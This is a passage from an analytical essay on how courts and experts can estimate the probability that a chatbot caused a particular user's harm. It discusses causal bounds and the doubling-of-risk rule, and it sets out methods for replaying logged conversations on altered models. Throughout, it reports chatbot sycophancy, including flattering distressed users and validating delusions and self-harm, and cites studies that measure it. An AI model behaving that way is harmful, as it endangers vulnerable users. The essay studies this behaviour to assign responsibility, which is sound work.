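A large, well-run trial shows how often harm occurs with and without the exposure, but those two rates don't determine the probability of causation in one case. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, give the example of a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took the medicine and is healthy, but she may have been healthy without it.

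The medicine may make a third of the children healthy and change nothing for the others. Then half of the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway, and the probability for Ann is 50 per cent. But the medicine may instead make two thirds of the children healthy and the remaining third ill. In that case every healthy child who took it is healthy because of it, and the probability for Ann is 100 per cent. Both accounts predict the same trial results, so even a larger trial couldn't show which is true.

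### Deriving the limits

The two rates do set limits on the answer. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, Murtas and Musio, 2018) gives another example, in which 30 per cent of the people who took a drug died, compared with 12 per cent of those who didn't. Let x be the percentage of people who would die with the drug and live without it. The trial fixes the totals in the table below, and x then determines the other entries.

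| | Would live without the drug | Would die without the drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would die with the drug | x | 30 − x | 30 |
| Would live with the drug | 88 − x | x − 18 | 70 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

No entry can be negative, so x must be between 18 and 30. For a patient who took the drug and died, the probability of causation is x/30, which is between 60 and 100 per cent.

The same steps work for any pair of rates. If p₁ is the rate of harm among the exposed, p₀ the rate among the unexposed and RR = p₁/p₀, then

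max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁).

When the exposure raises the risk, the lower limit equals the excess fraction, (RR − 1)/RR. For the drug, RR is 2.5, so the excess fraction is 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, credit these limits to the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, and show that narrowing them requires more data or assumptions.

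The limits already depend on the large assumption that there is no confounding, meaning that nothing that affects the risk of harm also affects who gets the exposure. A trial achieves this for its own subjects by assigning the exposure at random, but the investigator must also be able to treat the person in the lawsuit as a typical member of the trial. That is harder to justify for someone who chose to talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

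### When the harm is rare

Suppose a company randomly assigns users to a flattering chatbot or a plainer one, and that, in invented numbers, 4 per million users of the flattering version and 3 per million users of the plainer one die by suicide in a year. The relative risk is 1.33, so the probability of causation for someone who died by suicide after using the flattering version is at least 25 per cent. The formula for the upper limit gives 0.999997/0.000004, or about 250,000, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the upper limit is 100 per cent.

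At the lower limit, three of the four people who died would also have died with the plainer version. At the upper limit, all four would have lived with the plainer version, but three other people in every million would have died with it. The trial can't rule this out because 999,996 users of the flattering version survived, and any three of them might have died with the plainer one. The upper limit drops below 100 per cent only when the two rates of harm add up to more than 100 per cent, which never happens with suicide. So for a harm this rare, a company can't use group rates alone to show that its chatbot probably didn't cause a particular death.

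The probability of causation can have a high lower limit even when the harm is rare. Musio and Dawid (2023), in *Individual Causation with Biased Data*, consider a 20-year-old man who developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, within 28 days of a Covid-19 vaccination. His risk beforehand was about 3 in 10,000. But myocarditis is so much rarer without the vaccine that they put the probability that the vaccine caused his case at 97 per cent or more. Suicide is much less favourable for a plaintiff, because so many suicides have nothing to do with chatbots.

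### Assuming that the exposure never helps

An investigator can replace the range with a single number by assuming monotonicity, which means that the exposure never prevents the harm. The probability of causation then equals the lower limit of the range. In the drug table, nobody would die without the drug but live with it, so x − 18 = 0 and the probability is exactly 60 per cent. In the chatbot example, it is 25 per cent.

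Monotonicity, the assumption that the exposure never prevents harm, is very hard to check because it concerns how the same person would respond with and without the exposure. Tian and Pearl found a partial test for cases where researchers have both a trial and data on people who chose for themselves whether to be exposed. If the assumption holds, the people who chose can't have a lower rate of harm than the trial's unexposed group. A lower rate means that the assumption is wrong or that the two sets of people aren't comparable. A population can pass this test and still violate monotonicity.

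Monotonicity is doubtful for a chatbot, though it is plausible for asbestos and lung disease. A lonely man might survive a bad night because a warm, agreeable chatbot kept him company, whereas he would have closed a plainer one after two messages. If the flattering version saves one such person per million, it must also cause two of the four deaths rather than one to produce the same rates. The probability of causation then rises from 25 to 50 per cent.

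With the rates fixed, the more lives the flattering version saves, the more of the observed deaths it must have caused. A company's claim that its chatbot saves lives can therefore weaken its defence, even if the claim is true and matters when deciding whether to keep the chatbot on the market.

### The doubling-of-risk rule

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The lower limit on the probability of causation rises above 50 per cent when the relative risk rises above 2, and courts have often used this as a test of whether a product caused a person's illness. Whether a probability above 50 per cent is enough to justify blame is a separate question.

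If confounding is absent, a relative risk above 2 implies a probability of causation above 50 per cent. Tian and Pearl call this test conservative because the true probability may be much higher than the excess fraction. But a relative risk below 2 implies a probability below 50 per cent only if monotonicity holds. A judge who dismissed a claim because the relative risk was 1.33 would be treating the lowest value in a range from 25 to 100 per cent as the answer.

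Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, calls equating the two quantities without qualification one of the most common errors experts make, and says the error has entered judicial precedents and legislation. Greenland and Robins also object to the rule for reasons that don't depend on whether the exposure helps anyone.

One is that an exposure can bring forward a harm that would have happened later. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause as something that was necessary for the disease to occur when it did, so a factor that hastens a disease counts as a cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers follow 1,000 users of each version of a chatbot for five years, and 20 users in each group have a breakdown. The relative risk is 1 and the excess fraction is zero.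 Yet the flattering version may have brought 15 of its 20 breakdowns forward by two years. Recording the dates would show that breakdowns came earlier in that group, but it wouldn't identify whose breakdown the chatbot had hastened.

The other objection concerns harms that would have happened anyway, as in the earlier case of the reply on Monday and the forum message on Tuesday. Rothman and Greenland explain that a disease can have several causal mechanisms, so flattery might bring on a man's breakdown before his drinking would have caused one. Suppose there are 30 breakdowns per thousand users of the flattering version and 20 per thousand users of the plainer one. Even if monotonicity holds, flattery may have contributed to anywhere from 10 to all 30 of the breakdowns per thousand users of the flattering version.

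Both objections depend on what the court is asking. If it wants to know whether the person would have escaped the harm altogether, harms that were only hastened don't count, and the limits above apply. If it wants to know what caused the death on the day it happened, the excess fraction can be much too low. This matters in *Raine* because the complaint mentions a later date that Adam Raine had once set.

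### The case for the rule

Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who usually sides with defendants, uses the image of an urn to defend the use of relative risks in Schachtman Law's *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)*. If researchers expected 100 cases of a disease and observed 200, 100 are excess cases, and deciding whether a particular case is one of them is no better than tossing a coin. With a relative risk of 20, 95 per cent of the cases would be excess, and it would be perverse to tell a typical patient that the evidence has no bearing on his case.

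The argument is convincing for high relative risks. At a relative risk of 20, the probability of causation is at least 95 per cent, even if the exposure helps some people or hastens some harms. But the urn represents the excess cases as the only ones the exposure caused, which Greenland disputes. At a relative risk of 1.5, the excess fraction is 33 per cent, and the true probability could be anywhere from 33 to 100 per cent. The urn therefore gives much weaker support for denying causation when the relative risk is low than for finding it when the risk is high.

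Schachtman adds, in Schachtman Law's *Reference Manual* commentary, that doctors routinely apply group data to individual patients, for example when they use a risk score to predict heart disease. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks group data are irrelevant to individuals. However, a risk score predicts what will happen to a patient, which doesn't require knowing what would have happened to that patient under different conditions.

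Bias and confounding are a better practical reason to be wary of small relative risks. Schachtman quotes the epidemiologist Richard Doll, who wrote that at relative risks of about 2 or less "the problems of eliminating bias and confounding are immense". A study of people who chose their own exposure may report a relative risk of 1.5 even when the exposure has no effect. This is a good reason to doubt general causation until better studies exist, but it doesn't justify a fixed threshold of 2. Bias can hide a real effect as well as produce a false one, and a company can avoid most of the problem by assigning chatbot versions at random.

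American judges get much of their guidance on these matters from a handbook produced by the National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center. Its third edition includes *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, in which Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) wrote that using group studies to decide what caused one plaintiff's disease is "beyond the limits of epidemiology". They acknowledged that there is a substantial body of precedent in which courts have done so.

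The prologue to the fourth edition of the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) still describes epidemiology as the study of whether exposure in a population is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs. It presents toxicology and exposure measurement as companion fields that help experts judge whether an association is causal. In Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*, Schachtman made what he called a cursory comparison of the old and new epidemiology chapters and found a lot of material carried over. That overlap doesn't establish that the new chapter keeps the old position on individual plaintiffs or on doubling of risk, so a lawyer should quote the new chapter itself on either point.

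### Using facts about the person

Another objection to the rule is that the plaintiff may differ from the people in the study. According to Tian and Pearl, the statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark argued that epidemiological evidence can't capture everything specific to a plaintiff. Tian and Pearl reply that with enough detail every probability of causation would become 0 or 1, and that lawmakers can't have meant to demand this. They think a court should use the most specific features for which it has reliable data. This seems right, and the choice of features can change the result a great deal.

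In an example from Dawid and colleagues, the overall relative risk is 2, which puts the probability of causation between 50 and 100 per cent. The population is an even mix of two types of people, distinguished by a covariate, which is a characteristic a person had before the exposure. Among the first type, the outcome happens to 60 per cent of the exposed and 12 per cent of the unexposed, so the lower limit for them is 80 per cent. Among the second type, it happens to 12 per cent of the exposed and 24 per cent of the unexposed, so the lower limit is zero.

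The covariate can help even if nobody knows which type the plaintiff is. Five sixths of the exposed people who had the outcome are of the first type, so the lower limit for a plaintiff of unknown type is five sixths of 80 per cent, or 67 per cent. The limit rises above 50 per cent only because the exposure makes the outcome less likely for the second type.

### Using the steps in between

A mediator is something that happens between the exposure and the harm and passes on the effect. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of the people who took the drug died. If the drug can kill only by causing an internal reaction, that reaction is a mediator. It occurs in 25 per cent of people who take the drug and 2.5 per cent of those who don't. Of those who have the reaction, 90 per cent die, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't have it.

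The drug can cause a death by setting off a reaction that kills the patient. It causes a reaction in at most 25 per cent of people, and at most 90 per cent would die with a reaction but live without one, so the drug kills at most 0.25 × 0.90 = 22.5 per cent of all users this way. In principle it could also kill by preventing a reaction that would have protected someone, which adds at most 0.025 × 0.10 = 0.25 per cent. The drug therefore caused at most 22.75 of the 30 deaths per hundred users, which lowers the upper limit on the probability of causation from 100 to 76 per cent. The lower limit stays at 60 per cent.

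Learning what happened to the mediator in a particular case can raise the lower limit, though often not by much. In the schoolchildren example, Dawid and colleagues imagine splitting the route from medicine to health into infinitely many similar steps and confirming every one of them for Ann. Her lower limit would rise only from 50 to 58 per cent. Similarly, confirming every link between a chatbot's replies and a death would not by itself prove that the replies caused it, because each step might still have happened for some other reason.

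Evidence that a mediating step didn't happen can count against a cause much more strongly than evidence that it did happen counts for it. If the drug can kill only by causing the reaction, and tests show that a patient didn't have the reaction, the drug almost certainly didn't kill him.

Which step is investigated also matters. The same team imagines a row of 121 dominoes in which the fall of each one raises the next one's chance of falling from 0.5 to 99.5 per cent. If someone knocks over the first and the last also falls, the probability that the first fall caused the last is at least 46.1 per cent. Finding that the second domino fell raises this minimum only to 46.3 per cent, since it was nearly certain to fall, while finding that the middle one fell raises it to 50.1 per cent. In a chatbot case, this suggests looking for events about halfway between the replies and the harm, such as the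 user cancelling plans with friends, rather than for further proof that the user read the replies.

The gains from this kind of information are likely to be modest. *Causes of Effects* (2022) reports simulations with 100,000 randomly generated sets of probabilities for each type of causal structure. A covariate that accounted for all the confounding narrowed the average range from 22 to 17 percentage points, and a complete mediator narrowed it from 26 to 17. These figures are for a related quantity, the share of all people whose outcome depends on the exposure.

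### Combining a trial with people's own choices

Combining a trial with observational data, in which people chose their own exposure, can reveal something that neither reveals alone. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who chose to take a drug.

| Deaths per 1,000 people | Took the drug | Didn't take it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 16 | 14 |
| People who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

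Together, the two rows show that the drug killed Mr A, although each row alone seems to favour the manufacturer. The manufacturer relies on the trial, in which the excess fraction is only 2/16, or 12.5 per cent. The second row looks even better for the manufacturer, since people who chose the drug died much less often than people who avoided it.

To see why, suppose 2,000 people choose for themselves whether to take the drug, and half do. According to the trial, 14 per thousand, or 28 people, would die if none of them took it. Among the 1,000 who avoided the drug, 28 died, and they would also have died if nobody had taken it. They account for all 28 expected deaths, so none of the people who chose the drug would have died without it. Two of them did die, so the drug must have killed both.

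The general formula for the lower limit, when it isn't negative, is

PC ≥ [P(harm) − P(harm if nobody is exposed)] / P(exposed and harmed).

The first and last terms come from observational data, and the middle one comes from the trial. For Mr A, the result is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1.

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived these numbers, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the trial's death rate without the drug had been 15 per thousand instead of 14, the lower limit would have been zero. When the harm is rare, even a large trial can easily be wrong by that much. The method also requires both data sets to come from the same population.

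A chatbot company could assign some users at random to a flattering or a plain personality, let others choose, and count crises in all the groups. If the people most at risk avoided the flattering version, the randomized groups alone could seriously understate how many of the crises among those who chose it were caused by flattery.

### What confounding does to the limits

Without a trial, confounding can make the limits wrong in either direction. In one of Musio and Dawid's examples, the outcome happens to 68 per cent of both exposed and unexposed people. An analyst who ignored confounding would put the probability of causation between 0 and 47 per cent. But the exposure has opposite effects on two types of people in the population, and most people of each type ended up with the option that was worse for them. Taking the types into account puts the probability between 71 and 100 per cent.

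With chatbots, the more obvious danger is that confounding exaggerates the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattery has no effect on anyone. People who are already in despair have a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000, and everybody else has a rate of 1 per 100,000. If 40 per cent of people using the flattering version are in despair, but only 10 per cent of those using the plainer version are, the two groups will have rates of 4.6 and 1.9 per 100,000. The relative risk is 2.4, and the apparent lower limit on the probability of causation is 59 per cent. A court that applied the doubling rule would blame flattery for deaths it did not cause. Comparing the two versions separately among despairing users and among other users would bring the relative risk back to 1.

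### A worked case

A hypothetical woman used a flattering chatbot for a year and was then admitted to hospital in a suicidal crisis. The company had randomly assigned ten million users to the flattering version and ten million to a plainer one. Forty users of the flattering version had such a crisis, as did thirty users of the plainer one. These are again rates of 4 and 3 per million, so the probability that flattery caused her crisis is between 25 and 100 per cent.

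The investigator then learns that she had suicidal thoughts before she ever used a chatbot. Two million people in each group had a similar history.

| | Flattering version | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Crises among 2 million users with a history | 32 | 14 |
| Crises among 8 million users without one | 8 | 16 |
| All crises | 40 | 30 |

Among people like her, the relative risk is 32/14 ≈ 2.3, and the lower limit is 18/32 ≈ 56 per cent. In this example, her history of suicidal thoughts strengthens her case. Adam Raine's history could help either side, and only rates for people with such a history could show which.

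If her history is instead unknown, the lower limit is 18/40 = 45 per cent, because at least 18 of the 40 crises in the flattering group were due to flattery. The figures for people without a history also show that monotonicity fails, since the flattering version prevented some crises among them. An expert who had assumed monotonicity would have testified that the probability was exactly 25 per cent, which is too low.

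Next, the investigator finds that flattery works by drawing people away from their friends. Among users with a history, half of those who used the flattering version withdrew, compared with one eighth of those who used the plainer version. The crisis rate was 28 per million among those who withdrew and 4 per million among those who didn't. If flattery can cause a crisis only through withdrawal, the calculation used for the drug gives an upper limit of 91 per cent on the probability of causation.

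Her messages and her friends' memories may show whether she withdrew. If she did, the lower limit is the product of the excess fractions for the two steps. The excess fraction is (1/2 − 1/8)/(1/2) = 75 per cent for the step from flattery to withdrawal and (28 − 4)/28 ≈ 86 per cent for the step from withdrawal to crisis, so the lower limit is about 64 per cent. If she didn't withdraw, flattery could have caused her crisis only by keeping her among friends whose company harmed her, and the upper limit is 25 per cent.

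| What the investigator knows | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| She used the flattering version and had a crisis | 25% | 100% |
| She also had a history of suicidal thoughts | 56% | 100% |
| Withdrawal carries the whole effect, but hers is unknown | 56% | 91% |
| She withdrew from her friends | 64% | 100% |
| She didn't withdraw | 0% | 25% |

The last range lies entirely outside the one for unknown withdrawal. The two are consistent because each new fact about her changes the group she is compared with.

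The figures that depend on withdrawal are the least secure. The company assigned the chatbots at random, but not withdrawal. Worsening depression could confound the second step by making someone avoid her friends and also bringing on a crisis. Flattery might also work without withdrawal, for example by making a plan seem reasonable to someone who still sees her friends every day. If so, the 25 per cent limit for a woman who didn't withdraw would be wrong.

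All these calculations also treat the observed rates as exact, but chance alone could easily produce 40 crises in one group and 30 in the other. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that relative risk runs from about 0.8 to 2.1, so even with twenty million users the company couldn't be confident that flattery raised the overall risk at all. For users with a history, the interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.3, so the lower limit of 56 per cent could be anywhere from 18 to 77 per cent.

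## Replaying the conversation on altered models

An investigator can repeat part of a chatbot case, whereas nobody can bring back a person's headache to see whether it would have gone away without aspirin. A conversation does not change the model's parameters, and each reply depends only on those parameters, the text that the company's software gives the model, and some random numbers. Anyone who has the parameters and the text can therefore return the model to the point just before any reply in the log and generate that reply again as many times as necessary.

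The investigator replays the conversation on the original model and on a copy in which the suspected property is weaker. To make a less sycophantic copy, engineers could subtract the model's internal direction for sycophancy or repeat the disputed training stage without the suspect reward signal. The difference between the two sets of replies shows how much the property contributed to what the user read, but not what the user would have done after reading something else.

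AI companies and academics already replay conversations for other purposes. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, and had newer models write the chatbot's side again. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, replayed ChatGPT users' conversations on an unreleased model to forecast how often it would misbehave. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. A company that can replay conversations on a new model could presumably also replay one user's conversations with an old model, if it still has that model.

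Both teams replaced one whole model with another. GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-4o in many ways, so a better reply from GPT-5.4 would show that the harmful reply was avoidable, but not that sycophancy caused it. Attributing the harm to one property requires a copy of the original model that differs only in that property, as nearly as engineers can manage. The two projects are still the best guide to what can go wrong in a replay.

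### Restoring the original conditions

An expert needs more than a model's name to reproduce its behaviour. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran the same kinds of troubled conversation through the ChatGPT app and the developer interface, using versions that OpenAI describes as equivalent. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as escalation and reinforcing delusions, through the developer interface as in the app. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so an expert can't apply a standard correction. One version in the developer interface also completely reversed its behaviour within two months, under the same name.

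A proper replay of Adam Raine's conversations needs OpenAI's records of the model version, system prompt and memory on each date, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and the whole preceding conversation. The length of that conversation can greatly affect the model's responses. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts they were testing, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

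The investigator should check the restoration by replaying the original model on a random sample of turns and comparing the results with the log. If the model no longer behaves as it did, something is missing from the restoration. Williams and colleagues ran a similar check and found that differences between the test environment and the real product caused most of their largest errors. In the worst case, they had forecast a type of deception at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. An error that shrinks both models' rates by the same factor doesn't change the excess fraction, which depends only on their ratio, but the investigator can't assume that the error will affect both models equally.

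The sample has to be random because turns chosen for their terrible replies will look better on a second run, even if the restoration is perfect. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply half the time, and someone selects only the turns where it did. The log shows 100 per cent dangerous replies and the rerun about 50. In *DelusionEval*, delusional behaviour appeared in 86.2 per cent of the logged replies but only 50.3 per cent of the replies when GPT-4o was rerun. Selection partly explains this drop, because Moore and colleagues deliberately chose harmful stretches. They also lacked the system prompts, the memory and the exact model versions, and they couldn't identify the models behind about a quarter of the original replies. We can't tell from their figures how much each of these factors contributed to the drop.

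### Choosing, sampling and scoring

Each side could pick favorable turns from a long log, so the investigator should write down a rule for choosing turns before generating anything. In *Raine*, the rule might be to test every message in which he disclosed a plan or talked about telling someone. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts and scoring instructions before looking at the real-world results for GPT-5.4. They admit that they had changed their software after the model's release, and an opposing expert would ask about that kind of change.

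*DelusionEval* used only one reply per turn, which is enough for an average over hundreds of conversations but nearly useless for a dispute about a single reply. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that the investigator generates 100 replies from each model to the same message. The original validates a dangerous belief in 80 of its replies, and the altered model in 20. The relative risk is 4, so by the formula for the excess fraction, the probability that the sycophancy caused the validating reply is at least 75 per cent. Chance alone makes that figure uncertain. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 2.7 to 6.0, which puts the lower limit on the probability between 63 and 83 per cent.

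The investigator should shuffle the two sets of replies together and not tell the raters which model wrote each one. Even then, raters disagree about such material. The scores of Kirgis's two human raters correlated at only 0.41 for individual behaviours, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Moore and colleagues used a language model as the rater, with scoring instructions that had produced labels matching human ones 77.9 per cent of the time.

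Rating errors tend to make a real difference between the models look smaller. Suppose the original model gives harmful replies 80 per cent of the time and the altered model 20 per cent. If a rater misjudged 22 per cent of harmful replies and 22 per cent of harmless ones, those rates would appear to be 67 and 33 per cent. The lower limit on the probability that the altered property caused the harm would then fall from 75 to about 50 per cent. An investigator should therefore use several raters, publish their rate of agreement and show how much the result depends on that rate.

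### Holding the randomness fixed

A lawyer might want to know what the altered model would have written given the same random numbers that were drawn that night, which is a narrower question than how often it validates the belief. Researchers have developed a technique for answering this question called counterfactual token generation, where a "token" is a word fragment.

The technique relies on a way of sampling known as the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible fragment v, the program draws a random number u(v) from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the logarithm of the model's probability for that fragment, and picks the fragment with the highest total:

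x = argmaxᵥ [log p(v) + u(v)].

Using the Gumbel distribution makes each fragment win with probability p(v). All the randomness is in the numbers u(v), so the investigator can keep them, replace p with the altered model's probabilities, and see which fragment wins.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe a model that chooses between fragments A and B with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and selects A. If a change raises A's probability to 70 per cent, the same random numbers must select A again. In a longer test, they had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra and then renamed her Maeve. With new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few words. When they reused the original numbers, the opening stayed the same, but the captain was reunited with a lost love instead of ending up alone.

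Chatzi's team saved the state of the random number generator while the model was writing, so their method works on an old log only if the company did the same. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, instead use the original model's probabilities to draw random numbers that would have produced the recorded text, then feed those numbers to an altered model. Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so an investigator should repeat the procedure and report the range of replies.

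The result also depends on an assumption that no experiment can check. In the example with 80 and 20 validating replies, a single random number between 0 and 1 might decide each reply, with the original model validating the belief whenever the number is below 0.8. If the altered model does so whenever the number is below 0.2, it would also have validated the belief in a quarter of the cases where the original did, so the probability that the sycophancy made the difference is 75 per cent. If the altered model instead does so whenever the number is above 0.8, it never validates the belief when the original does, and the probability is 100 per cent. The altered model validates the belief 20 per cent of the time on both accounts, so more runs couldn't show which is true, as with the schoolchildren's medicine.

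*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) showed that the same problem arises with more than two possible outcomes. Oberst and Sontag chose the Gumbel method because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability, which means the outcome can't switch to an alternative unless that alternative has become more likely relative to the original outcome. With only two outcomes, this condition implies monotonicity. The condition is reasonable, but it is an assumption made by the investigator.

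Ravfogel and colleagues defend the choice of Gumbel noise with a theorem. If there are more than two options, and each has a fixed score plus independent noise of the same kind, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. The assumption about scores and noise comes from an old theory of how people make choices, and they describe relying on it as an appeal to precedent. According to *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022), many other mechanisms also satisfy counterfactual stability, so analysts should report the range of answers they allow. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the technique always raises the probability of the fragment that the original model chose. This biases the result towards finding that the altered model would have written the same thing, which favours the company.

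Even a complete record of the company's sampling program wouldn't fully solve the problem. Some programs divide the line from 0 to 1 among the fragments in a fixed order, as in the example with a single random number. The altered model's reply could then depend on the order in which a programmer listed the vocabulary, which is a poor basis for deciding who is responsible for a death.

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), sharing random numbers between models allowed researchers to reach the same conclusions on standard tests with up to 75 per cent fewer samples. For the causal claim, however, an investigator should rely on the two rates and the range of 75 to 100 per cent that they support. A reply generated with the original random numbers can illustrate the finding, but an expert shouldn't present it as what the chatbot would have written that night.

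### From the reply to the harm

The replay covers only the link from the sycophancy to the reply. Suppose that other evidence puts the probability that the reply caused the harm at 40 per cent, which is again an invented figure. The log shows that the user did receive the validating reply, so the investigator can multiply the two links, as in the case of the woman who withdrew from her friends. By this rule, which Dawid and colleagues proved, the probability that sycophancy caused the harm through this reply is at least

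0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30, or 30 per cent.

Even if the replay puts the first link at 100 per cent, the result is only 40 per cent, because the second link is 40 per cent. More runs can't raise it. A company might spend a lot of money disputing the replay even though the evidence about the user is weaker.

Multiplying the two figures requires the links to be independent: whether the altered model would have replied differently must be unrelated to whether the user would have escaped harm without the reply. The two may well be related. For example, a less sycophantic model might handle openly desperate messages best, but the people who write them might also be the ones who will come to harm whatever they read.

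Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of night. On the first, the probabilities for the two links are 100 and 10 per cent, and on the second they are 50 and 70 per cent. The averages are still 75 and 40 per cent, which multiply to 30 per cent, but the probability of the whole chain is now (0.10 + 0.35) / 2, or 22.5 per cent. If the 10 and 70 per cent are swapped, it is 37.5 per cent. An investigator can reduce this error by estimating both links for users in a similar state, where such data exist.

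The calculation also assumes that sycophancy contributed to the harm only through the disputed reply. This is hard to believe of a conversation lasting months, because earlier flattery may already have made the user trust the chatbot or talk less to his family. The 30 per cent therefore applies to one reply, and the probability that the model's sycophancy over the whole conversation caused the harm could be higher. Adding up the figures for several replies wouldn't give that probability, since each reply influenced what the user wrote next.

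### When the conversation would have gone differently

If a replay starts in the middle of the log, the original model's flattery appears in the context as the altered model's own earlier replies, and the altered model tends to continue in the same way. In a December 2025 post on users' well-being, Anthropic describes testing whether newer Claude models can recover in real conversations that older ones began. Claude Opus 4.5 was at least 70 per cent less sycophantic than Opus 4.1 in new conversations. When it took over older conversations that might have contained sycophancy, it changed course appropriately only 10 per cent of the time.

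Anthropic didn't select those conversations for bad replies, and it attributes the low score mainly to training that made Opus 4.5 push back less. Even so, a replay from a late point in the log is likely to understate the effect of the sycophancy, because with a less sycophantic model the conversation might never have reached that point. If the gap between the two models widens when the replay starts earlier, that is a sign of this problem. The investigator should therefore start from several points, including one before the first clearly sycophantic reply, and report all the results. For Adam Raine, the earliest point might be in the autumn of 2024.

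If the replay starts early, the user's next message in the log no longer fits once the altered model gives a different reply. He may be thanking the chatbot for agreeing when it has just disagreed. Moore's team and the OpenAI researchers both avoid this by scoring each new reply, discarding it and returning to the real log for the next turn. This stops the altered model's earlier replies from affecting later tests, but it produces a series of separate replies rather than an alternative conversation.

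Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts in early experiments. But they were forecasting average rates over huge numbers of conversations, where users' different reactions can cancel out. A case about one person may depend entirely on how that person would have reacted, such as whether Adam Raine would have left the sign for his family if ChatGPT had encouraged him to.

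Another language model could play the user to continue the new conversation. Kirgis and colleagues tested chatbots this way, with the model Kimi K2 playing a person in a troubled conversation. Nobody has shown that such a simulation can predict what a particular distressed person would write, let alone do. According to *SimulatorArena* (2025), no earlier benchmark measured whether simulated users are good substitutes for real ones, even in everyday tasks.

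Later evidence on simulated users is discouraging. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared them with people in the United States working with AI agents on the same tasks. On tasks where the agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks where they succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated users, they succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with people. The simulation therefore underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others, even though the tasks had a clear measure of success.

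An investigator can test a simulated user by hiding the later part of the log and checking whether the simulation predicts the person's real messages, including when he mentioned his family or stopped writing. Different simulators should also give similar results. Passing both tests would only show that the simulation imitates him in the conversation that took place. Simulated conversations can suggest how the conversation might have gone and which turns deserve a closer look, but an expert shouldn't use them to supply the 40 per cent figure in the worked example.

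### When the altered model differs in other ways

A replay can isolate the effect of sycophancy only if the altered copy is otherwise the same, but changing one behaviour of a model tends to affect others. Ravfogel and colleagues edited a small model to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The edit was among the most precise they tested, yet it typically changed 10 to 15 per cent of the text in unrelated sentences. When they regenerated sentences about the Louvre, 45.4 per cent still placed it in Paris.

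Changes to broader tendencies can also spread. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on data about personal guidance and found that it was half as sycophantic as its predecessor when people asked for relationship advice, with improvements in other areas too. Such spread, though welcome in a product, makes an experiment harder to interpret. If a less sycophantic copy also refuses more requests, its safer replies may come from the refusals, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute them to the reduced sycophancy. This matters in *Raine*, where the parents mainly blame the loss of a refusal rule.

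To detect such side effects, raters should score every reply for refusals, warmth, factual accuracy and referrals to help, as well as for sycophancy. Moore and colleagues checked separately for refusals, which made up 5.4 per cent of replies overall but 13.6 per cent in the conversations chosen to test whether a model validates feelings about self-harm. The investigator could then compare the two models using only the replies that aren't refusals, though the two remaining sets may no longer be alike.

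Making the altered copy in more than one way is a better safeguard. If steering and retraining both reduce validation from about 80 to 20 per cent but have different side effects, those side effects are less likely to explain the drop. Engineers can also make a control copy by changing the model's activations by the same amount as in steering, but in an arbitrary direction. If the control's rate of validation falls to 50 per cent, much of the apparent effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

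If the company deleted the original weights, the investigator can use the closest surviving version of the model, after checking that it behaves like the original on a random sample of turns from the log. If it rarely gives replies like the recorded ones, altering it will reveal little about why the original gave them.

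## Separating the model's part from the user's part

An investigator can also replay a conversation on the same model with the user's messages changed. This tests the main alternative explanation in *Raine*, that Adam Raine's own conduct caused the harm. OpenAI's filing lists "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" as possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. Some of these kinds of conduct may have made no difference to what the chatbot wrote.

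### What people call misuse

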